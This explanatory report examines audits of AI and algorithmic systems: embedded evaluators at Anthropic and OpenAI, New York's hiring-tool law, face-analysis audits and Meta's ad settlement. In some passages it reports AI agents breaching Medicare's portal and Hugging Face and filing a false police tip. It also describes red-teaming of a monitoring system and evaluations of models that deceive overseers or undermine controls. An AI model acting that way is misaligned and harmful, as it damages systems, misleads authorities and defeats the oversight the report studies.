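California has considered a register of auditors and a system of private certifiers. In *California creates independent AI auditors*, Belsky (2026) reported in October that two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, were central to the state's effort to oversee AI in workplaces. The headline suggests that the bills had become law, but Belsky also describes the state as "moving to create" this oversight, so their status in December 2026 is uncertain. The 2025 drafts show how each bill approached the auditor's conflict of interest, though later amendments may have changed the details.

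Under the 2025 draft of AB 1405, the state's Government Operations Agency would keep a public register of AI auditors. Auditors would have to enrol before doing an audit required by state law, and anyone could report an enrolled auditor for misconduct. This would raise b and L a little, because disappointed job applicants and the auditor's former employees would have somewhere to complain. Companies would still choose and pay their auditors.

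The 2025 draft of SB 813, a more ambitious bill, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm their systems caused. With several certifiers to choose from, a developer would have had reason to pick the most lenient, much like the car owners. The Attorney General could have withdrawn a designation, so honest certification would have depended on how closely that office watched the certifiers.

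### Evaluators inside AI companies

The most advanced AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices and examine their internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls these evaluations embedded assessments. In the first one, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators the same access as employees.

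Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closer of the two to that promise. Anthropic says it has started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Akinai describes their access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. According to Boero (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive material. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

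OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for the first phase of its embedded assessments. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, sets out common protocols, including conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Two of the evaluators have described their terms in detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

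| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, in what Anthropic's chief executive has promised will be a continuing arrangement | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risk assessments | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
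| Access | Close to that of the company's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive material | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
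| Publication | No veto | Two reports, with limits on using conversations with staff | Transluce has editorial control, but can publish nothing about internal-only models |

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will investigate, but thinks OpenAI is retreating from the pledge.

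OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI's tests overlook deception, because the public could keep relying on those tests in the meantime.

The terms do give the auditors a valuable right to say what is missing. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.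 OpenAI therefore has some reason not to refuse, although readers may struggle to judge how serious an undisclosed finding is.

The restriction on what Transluce can disclose about internal-only models is more worrying. If Transluce discovered that an unreleased model was deceiving its overseers, it could tell the company and the committee but not the public. Yet Charnock and colleagues argue that developers' internal use of AI is a high-priority source of risk, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal.

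### Money and access

Payment varies more than the other terms. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy, to evaluate its models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which does not yet exist. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

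Accenture earns roughly $70 billion a year. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, it would make up about 0.3% of the firm's revenue, so Accenture could survive losing the contract. But it also makes money by helping other companies adopt AI, and a damning report on Claude might be awkward for that business. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture uses Claude Code heavily, so it is doubtful that it meets the criterion on operational dependence.

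Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, an approach Goodfire reportedly turned down. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but a team whose main job is to help the developers is not well placed to hold them to account.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on a company for future access. Transluce hopes to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the details are not final. Access to a frontier company's models is very valuable to a research organisation, so V is large even without a fee. Evaluators sometimes resist this pressure without being punished for it. METR, for example, criticised one of Anthropic's risk arguments in May and received the wider access in October.

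Charnock and colleagues recommend terms that would make evaluators less dependent on the developer's goodwill. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would receive any information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason for refusing. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and evaluators would state whether redactions affected their conclusions. Even narrow redactions can remove a lot of evidence. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research.

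Better terms would still leave the company choosing its evaluator. Illinois's SB 315 also leaves that choice to the company, requiring large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. Anthropic likens METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Anthropic selected METR and no law obliges it to keep METR on. National banks in the United States pay for their own supervision through fees to a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but the agency sends the examiners and a bank cannot replace them.

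## What can regulators, affected people and the public do with audit findings?

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers post summaries of bias audits on their own websites but do not have to send them to DCWP, the city department that enforces the law. No one is required to read the audits, and the department, job applicants and everyone else have to look for them. A bank examiner's findings, by contrast, go to an agency that can order the bank to change.

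### What the city's regulator did with the audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt summarize it in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but the law firm DLA Piper reports the same main findings in a note to employers, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

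DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. One company may account for several of these violations, and a full investigation might not confirm all of them. The state's auditors had a plausible explanation for the gap. DCWP's staff had not used the department's own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office.

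The way DCWP chose the 32 companies is a bigger problem than the miscount. Researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and DCWP took the companies from those lists. An employer that had ignored the law completely could not have been on either one. DCWP told the state's auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this review could not have shown how many other employers should have published audits and had not.

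For everyone else, DCWP relied on complaints, and it received only two, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The state's auditors tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

Lost calls only partly explain why so few complaints were recorded. If three-quarters of real complaints were also lost, the two recorded would imply about eight attempts in two years. Some people may have given up because the online instructions were unclear. Many more probably never knew that software had scored them, or that an audit should exist.

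DCWP had not asked for this job, and its commissioner at the time told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the administration before last had given it no new resources for the work (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). After the state's audit, DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track when annual audits fall due, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state had found.

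Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in January 2026. WilmerHale reports that the department now has a Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations that rely on data. DCWP's first priorities under Levine were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). But in March, Levine told the Council that DCWP lacked the "experience or expertise" to regulate biometric recognition, such as face scanning in shops (*Testimony of Deputy Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026).

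A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP, with an online portal for complaints. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. A portal should at least stop complaints from going to the wrong agency. It would help less with finding employers that don't disclose their tools, which DCWP had declined to do.

### Incidents that cannot wait for an audit

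Even a diligent regulator would learn of some harms too late if it relied on a yearly audit. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

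In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, so it probably did little damage. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A public body learns from an incident report that something has happened to its own system, and when. The Australian government could then check its records for damage, and the Philadelphia police could make sure no detective was following a false lead. A periodic audit is a poor substitute. If incidents happen at random times and an auditor visits once a year, the victim waits six months on average for the next visit, and longer for the report. Even then, the auditor might not have examined the affected records.

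A legal deadline would help with only part of the delay. EU data protection law, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours after it becomes aware of a personal data breach to tell its regulator. A company that takes seven weeks to notice an intrusion and then reports it the next day has met the deadline. An auditor could address the seven-week delay by staging intrusions and measuring how long the company takes to notice them.

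The number of reports is also a bad measure of safety, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks. A regulator that punished companies simply for having many reports would encourage companies to monitor their agents less closely.

### Searching as a job applicant would

Under Local Law 144, people scored by a hiring tool are supposed to receive a notice that the employer uses it and access to the audit summary. To find out whether they do, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell students for *Null Compliance* (2024) to search for these documents as an applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

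The study recorded 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Some employers put the documents in their website footer, and others put them among answers to careers questions or in a long list of privacy policies and diversity statements. Fewer than a third of the documents that students marked as possible audits were audits, though the researchers had told them to record anything plausible. Consumer Reports emailed the employers and found two audits that the students had missed.

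The study's sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so its findings may not apply to warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. But audits were still scarce after the first few months. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

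### Null compliance

The students found no published audit for 373 of the 391 employers, but the study's main point is that nobody can tell whether those employers broke the law. Such an employer may not use a hiring tool at all. It may use one without having heard of the law, or have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and kept it private. It may also have put the documents in an email to applicants or on a part of its website that the students did not reach.

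Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, because the public cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit has broken the law. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 253 had not. Anywhere from zero to 95% of the employers could therefore have broken the law by not publishing. A longer search might turn up a few more audits, but it would not show why the other employers had published none.

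Asking employers whether the law applies to them does little to settle the question. Of the 26 that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said it did not. They may well have been right, because the law covers a tool only if the employer gives its output enough weight. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different obligations, and outsiders cannot see how much weight recruiters give a score. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

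Some employers have responded to the law by giving up the tools. One told the researchers that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had avoided them altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. This is evidence that a disclosure rule can change what companies do, but it does not show that discrimination has fallen, since the recruiters who replaced the software may be more biased and no law requires employers to measure that.

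Wright and colleagues would define the tools by their purpose, so that the law would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give the result. They also want employers to submit audits to a common repository in a consistent format. The City of New York (2025) itself lists the lack of a central place for reports among the law's limitations.

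A repository would end null compliance only if employers without audits also had to file something. For instance, the city could make every large employer declare each year whether it uses such a tool. Failing to file would then be a clear violation, and if an employer's declaration was false, investigators would have a specific statement to disprove.

### What can an applicant do with an impact ratio?

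An applicant who does find the audit may not know what an impact ratio of 0.8 for women means, because the law doesn't even require the summary to explain that a lower ratio is worse. Wright and colleagues found 13 distinct reports and judged that none explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

The impact ratio is useful for finding unfairness between groups, but even an applicant who understands it can't use it to work out whether she has a better chance with the tool or with the employer's recruiters. Say the tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 0.8. If recruiters working without the tool would advance 30% of each, their ratio is a perfect 1, but a woman has a better chance with the tool. If they would advance 60% of men and 45% of women, their ratio is only 0.75, yet she is better off with them. Wright and colleagues therefore want employers to report figures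 for the alternative as well.

The applicant may not have a choice in any case. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer does not have to provide another selection process unless some other law requires it, for example because of a disability. DLA Piper describes the notice as telling applicants of their right to "opt out" by requesting another process or an accommodation, but if no other law applies, the applicant can only make the request or decide not to apply.

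In October 2026 the same department, DCWP, proposed a rule that would require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an automated customer service system and let them talk to a person instead (Sundaram, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, 2026). If the rule is adopted, customers will have a firmer right to deal with a person than job applicants do.

An individual explanation would tell the rejected applicant more about her own case. American lenders already have to give the main reasons when they refuse credit. If an employer had to do the same, she might learn that the tool had lowered her score because of a two-year gap in employment. She could correct the dates if they were wrong, or explain the gap in her next application. But she would not learn whether the tool had given higher scores to men with similar gaps, because that requires figures comparing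 groups of applicants. Even an accurate explanation would not by itself reverse a bad decision.

A right to challenge the decision addresses that last problem if the reviewer has the authority to reverse the decision and doesn't simply defer to the score. In hiring, the reviewer also has to act before the job is filled. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right of this kind for certain decisions made solely by automated means. But each challenge fixes only one case. If a faulty rule rejects 1,000 people and ten appeal successfully, the other 990 remain rejected unless somebody traces the appeals back to the rule.

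These measures work best together. She learns from the notice that there is something to challenge, finds grounds in the explanation, and can use the group figures to see whether others have the same complaint. New York's law provides a weak version of the notice and, if she can find the audit, the group figures.

A right to sue over a missing notice or audit would strengthen enforcement somewhat. Local Law 144 does not give applicants that right, although they can still sue over discrimination under other laws. New York took the opposite approach with shops that collect biometric data, which must post a sign at the entrance. Levine told the Council that customers enforce that law through private lawsuits and that DCWP's only role was to write the sign. If applicants could sue over a missing notice or audit, their lawyers could demand records showing whether a particular employer used a covered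 tool, but an applicant would first need some reason to suspect that it did.

### Registers and the people who use them

Voters, journalists and researchers can use audit findings even if they have never dealt with the system themselves. For government algorithms, they often start with a register, a public list of the tools that agencies use. A register leaves out anything the agencies don't report.

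In 2023 New York's state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audited a sample of New York City agencies, including the police, schools and child welfare, and concluded that "NYC does not have an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023). City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported in August that a follow-up audit found the city had only partly carried out the recommendations. The city had written definitions of AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess risks. But it still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, relied on agencies to report their own tools, and made some risk assessments voluntary. It also had no formal process for hearing the public's concerns.

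The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more fully or using more tools, and nobody can tell which without a complete inventory. The problem is similar to null compliance by employers, because a resident who finds no entry for, say, a child welfare tool cannot tell whether the agency has no such tool or did not report it.

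A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June, is supposed to evaluate agencies' tools and create a process for complaints. In July, City Hall said the office was moving ahead and had six positions in the budget, but it had announced nothing further by the August report.

An incomplete list can still help people who know what to ask. It may lead them to better evidence, such as the code and test results that reporters obtained from Amsterdam. In New York, the ACLU and Cornell lists served as a partial register. DCWP took its 32 companies from them, and the state's auditors then used the same companies to show how much DCWP had missed.

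Outsiders can also preserve audits that companies later remove. One employer took down an audit that showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues know about it because other researchers had archived a copy. The employer did not answer their questions, so it is unclear whether it removed the audit to hide a bad result or because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

### Lessons from restaurant windows

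The classic test of whether disclosure changes conduct comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display their latest hygiene inspection grade. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and customers became more responsive to hygiene. They estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%, and attributed this partly to cleaner kitchens and not just to customers moving to better restaurants. For years this was a leading example for advocates of regulation by disclosure.

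Jin and Leslie compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California. That is a sensible method if the two places would otherwise have followed the same path:

estimated effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) revisited the question with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, and their results did not support the reported effect on illness. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before grading began. Suppose a normal year brings 100 admissions in each place, but the outbreak raises admissions in Los Angeles to 125 in the "before" period. When the outbreak ends and admissions return to 100, the formula gives a fall of 25, or 20%, even if the grades had no effect.

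The researchers also applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent benefit. This is strong evidence against the original estimate, because grade cards in Los Angeles should not prevent food poisoning in San Diego. Grades could still have a smaller benefit that is hard to detect.

The reanalysis does not settle why inspection scores were higher. Restaurants may have become cleaner, or inspectors may have scored more generously once a low score could drive customers away. In an algorithmic audit, companies could similarly improve the published ratio by choosing different data, without changing the tool.

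Conditions for disclosure are also much better in restaurants than in hiring. A diner sees a single letter grade at the door while choosing where to eat, and can easily go elsewhere. A job applicant has to search a website for a table of ratios, and may need the job regardless. If the health benefits of disclosure are uncertain even for restaurants, legislators should not count on applicants' choices to make hiring tools fairer. Disclosure seems more promising when regulators, lawyers or the vendor's large customers read it.

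### What should stay confidential?

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Source code and training data may be valuable to competitors. A detailed description of a security flaw could help attackers until the company fixes it, and test questions are harder to reuse once an auditor has published them. None of these reasons applies to a table of selection rates, which reveals almost nothing about how a tool works.

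The fear of lawsuits is harder to answer. A bad ratio can be evidence in a discrimination case, and a good one is not a complete defence, so an employer takes a legal risk by obeying the law. A company that cared only about money would publish if

chance of a fine for not publishing × fine > added chance of a lawsuit from publishing × cost of the lawsuit

Local Law 144 allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues convert to a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. They expect federal or private cases to cost much more, although one federal settlement they cite, over software that rejected all older applicants, was for $365,000. Suppose a company that hides its audit has a 1% chance of the maximum fine, and publishing makes a $365,000 settlement two percentage points more likely. Publishing then costs $7,300 on average and hiding the audit costs $5,475.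 If enforcement raised the chance of a fine to 5%, hiding it would cost about $27,000. The size of the fine may matter less than the chance of receiving it, and DCWP found one problem among 32 companies.

Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This can make bad results look much rarer than they are. If 60 employers get good results and 40 get bad ones, but only 54 of the 60 and four of the 40 publish, about 7% of the published audits will be bad, compared with 40% of all audits.

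Wright and colleagues suspect this kind of distortion because so few published ratios were below 0.8, while auditors said that many tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. But a tool fails if just one of its ratios is below 0.8, so many tools could fail even if few ratios are low and the published results aren't distorted. The auditors' testimony about withheld reports is better evidence of distortion.

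One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that would stop others from using a published audit against the employer in court. It should produce more candid audits, but rejected applicants would lose evidence they might need. A compromise would protect the employer for a limited period, say six months, and only if it fixed the disparity. Without some protection, lawyers will keep looking for ways to learn the results privately. After the comptroller's audit, DLA Piper suggested that employers consider a "privileged review" of their bias audits by outside counsel, which the employer could normally keep out of court.

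Giving the full report to a regulator and a shorter version to the public would protect most genuine secrets. The public version could contain what New York's summary already does, plus the tool's version and a description of anything withheld. But this works only if the regulator reads the rest carefully. DCWP identified one problem in public documents, and it relied on lists compiled by researchers. The researchers could not have compiled those lists if the documents had been confidential.

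## Do organisations fix what audits find?

Organisations sometimes fix what an audit finds, but usually only the fault that the auditor measured. The evidence is thin because few people retest a system after it has been corrected. Most audits are internal, as *Can AI be Auditable?* points out, so the public does not always hear about the faults that companies corrected and is even less likely to hear about those they did not.

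### Naming the makers of face-analysis software

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. The software guesses whether a face in a photograph is a man's or a woman's. The test photographs were portraits of members of parliament, chosen to include many women and many people with darker skin. The software rarely misclassified lighter-skinned men, but it got between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women wrong. The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018, in a study called *Gender Shades*.

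Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The table gives the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
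| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two companies took about six months. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates also fell, so the companies did not have to sacrifice accuracy to narrow the gap. But IBM's product still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

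The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that public naming led the audited companies to improve. It cannot prove this, because nobody ran the same test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Amazon's gap might have been even wider then, in which case it was improving without an audit. But IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, so it is hard to believe that the audit had no effect.

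Amazon also released an update after the 2019 study named it. *Saving Face* (2020) then tested several products on a different set of photographs and found that companies that had been through a public audit had smaller gaps than the others. The results on new photographs show that these companies had not simply tuned their software to the original portraits.

However, *Saving Face* also found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in guessing sex, the only task on which researchers had publicly audited both companies. This suggests that outside audits may give companies a reason to fix only the task under scrutiny. That would be a serious limitation, because face software has more dangerous uses, such as helping police match a suspect's photograph to a name. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, covering most of the industry, and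 found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

IBM reported more progress than the re-audit found. Its own version of the test gave an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Amazon's objection to the ACLU's test of Congress also concerned the confidence setting.

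The correction also had a downside for people outside the test. IBM built a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr. The site's users had agreed to let others reuse their pictures, but could hardly have expected them to end up in a face-recognition dataset.

Two years after the first audit, the companies did more than improve accuracy. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced it was leaving the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for a year and later extended the pause, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a federal law. In 2022 Microsoft announced it would retire the features that guess a person's sex, age and emotions, which removed the task tested in the original audit from its general product. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but it took mass protests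 to get the withdrawals, and not all of the withdrawals were permanent. The Verge reported in 2023 that IBM had signed a contract of about $70 million with the British government for a biometrics system that includes face recognition.

### A health algorithm that predicted spending

Cooperation with researchers can also produce a correction, at least in theory. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to pick patients for a programme that offered extra help, with dedicated nurses and easier appointments. The software scored patients by the likely cost of their care, and those in the top 3% qualified automatically.

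Cost was a poor measure of need because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same help, and at the qualifying score they had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

The study's best-known figures are 17.7%, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically, and 46.5%, what that share would have been without the bias. The researchers produced the second figure with a simulation that swapped the healthiest white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital can't know in advance. People often mistake the 46.5% for the result of giving the algorithm a better target.

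Changing what the model predicts would have achieved less. The researchers trained their own models on the same hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second share is nearly double the first but far below 46.5%.

The researchers then contacted the developer, which newspapers identified as Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth. Optum repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers worked unpaid with the company on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

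This is a better response than most auditors get, and it came with outside pressure, since New York State's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth demanding that it show the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. But the 84% figure comes from a trial on stored records, so it doesn't show whether more Black patients got a nurse. That would require comparing enrolments at hospitals before and after they switched to a corrected version, and no such comparison appears to have been published. Any change would also have depended on hospitals adopting the new version and on doctors, who could still refer patients to the programme or leave them out.

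### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta changed its advertising system under the threat of a court judgment, and it had to meet numerical targets. By 2019, researchers had shown that Facebook could deliver an advertisement mostly to one sex or race even if the advertiser aimed it at everyone. The company settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance that year and changed some of its targeting tools, but a later outside audit found the replacements were still biased.

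The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022. According to the department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act to determine who would see housing advertisements. Meta settled within days. It agreed to stop using one of the tools from 2019 for housing, to build a new delivery system, and to pay $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Act. The penalty equalled about half a minute of Meta's revenue that year, which was about $117 billion, so the important part of the settlement was the obligation to build the new system.

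*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta's Variance Reduction System works. Meta fills each advertising space through an automatic auction among the advertisements aimed at the person viewing it. The winner depends on the advertiser's bid, how likely the person is to click, and the quality of the advertisement. If a housing advertisement is reaching too few women, the new system raises the bid for users whose addition to the audience would correct the balance, or lowers it for others.

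The settlement measures the imbalance as follows:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of the advertisement's impressions − group's baseline share|

An impression is one showing of an advertisement. The baseline is the group's share of all the advertising Meta showed to eligible users over the previous 30 days. If women's baseline is 50% but they receive 60% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%, which means Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the baseline.

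Meta must keep the variance below 10% for a specified share of housing advertisements, and below 5% for a smaller share. The consultancy Guidehouse checks the results every four months. These are the figures for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, from Guidehouse's first review and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers May to August 2024.

| Measure | First target | First result | 2024 target | 2024 result |
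|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target as the targets rose. Few other audits of algorithms have both a required number and a record of the company reaching it. Still, almost a third of these advertisements had a racial variance above 5% in 2024, which the settlement allowed.

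### How far to trust the compliance figures

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's, with a difference of 0.0% on every measure. The match is limited evidence, because Guidehouse applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta had supplied. Meta also proposed Guidehouse and pays it, though the Justice Department had to consent. Guidehouse built artificial data to test Meta's methods and found that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta must be of a user's race, which it infers from surname and neighbourhood, before counting that user. It judged Meta's choice conventional and the other problems too small to change its conclusion. Guidehouse could not place its own advertisements to see who received them.

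Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system by running 36 pairs of advertisements for products such as hair treatments, golf and university courses, each with a budget of $20 for one day. The two advertisements in each pair were identical, except that the researchers labelled one as a housing advertisement to switch the system on. In the 18 pairs that tested for race, the racial variance was always above 10% without the system. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15.

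Part of that improvement came from how the researchers measured it. They couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the advertisements that ran with the system on, and those advertisements were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But the system clearly had an effect. In all three repetitions, Black users received 60% to 65% of the impressions for the hair product with the system off, and 43% to 44% with it on.

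With the system on, advertisements also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the average cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using the hair advertisement, both groups saw less of it. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because the gap narrows when the better-served group loses and nobody gains. The tests were small and brief, so the cost to a national campaign may differ.

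None of this breaks the settlement, because its targets do not depend on cost or the number of people reached. If men and women each make up half of the baseline, Meta could show an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance would be zero. The targets also count every advertisement equally, however many impressions it receives. Using a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements, Imana and colleagues found that if Meta used its permitted exceptions for the largest 19%, about 79% of all impressions would escape the correction. They do not claim that Meta does this, but nobody could rule it out from Guidehouse's figures without a breakdown by advertisement size.

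Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, with much weaker results. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as credit or employment, 55% to 60% of its impressions went to Black users, close to the share with no correction. The software was supposedly the same, but no target applied to these categories.

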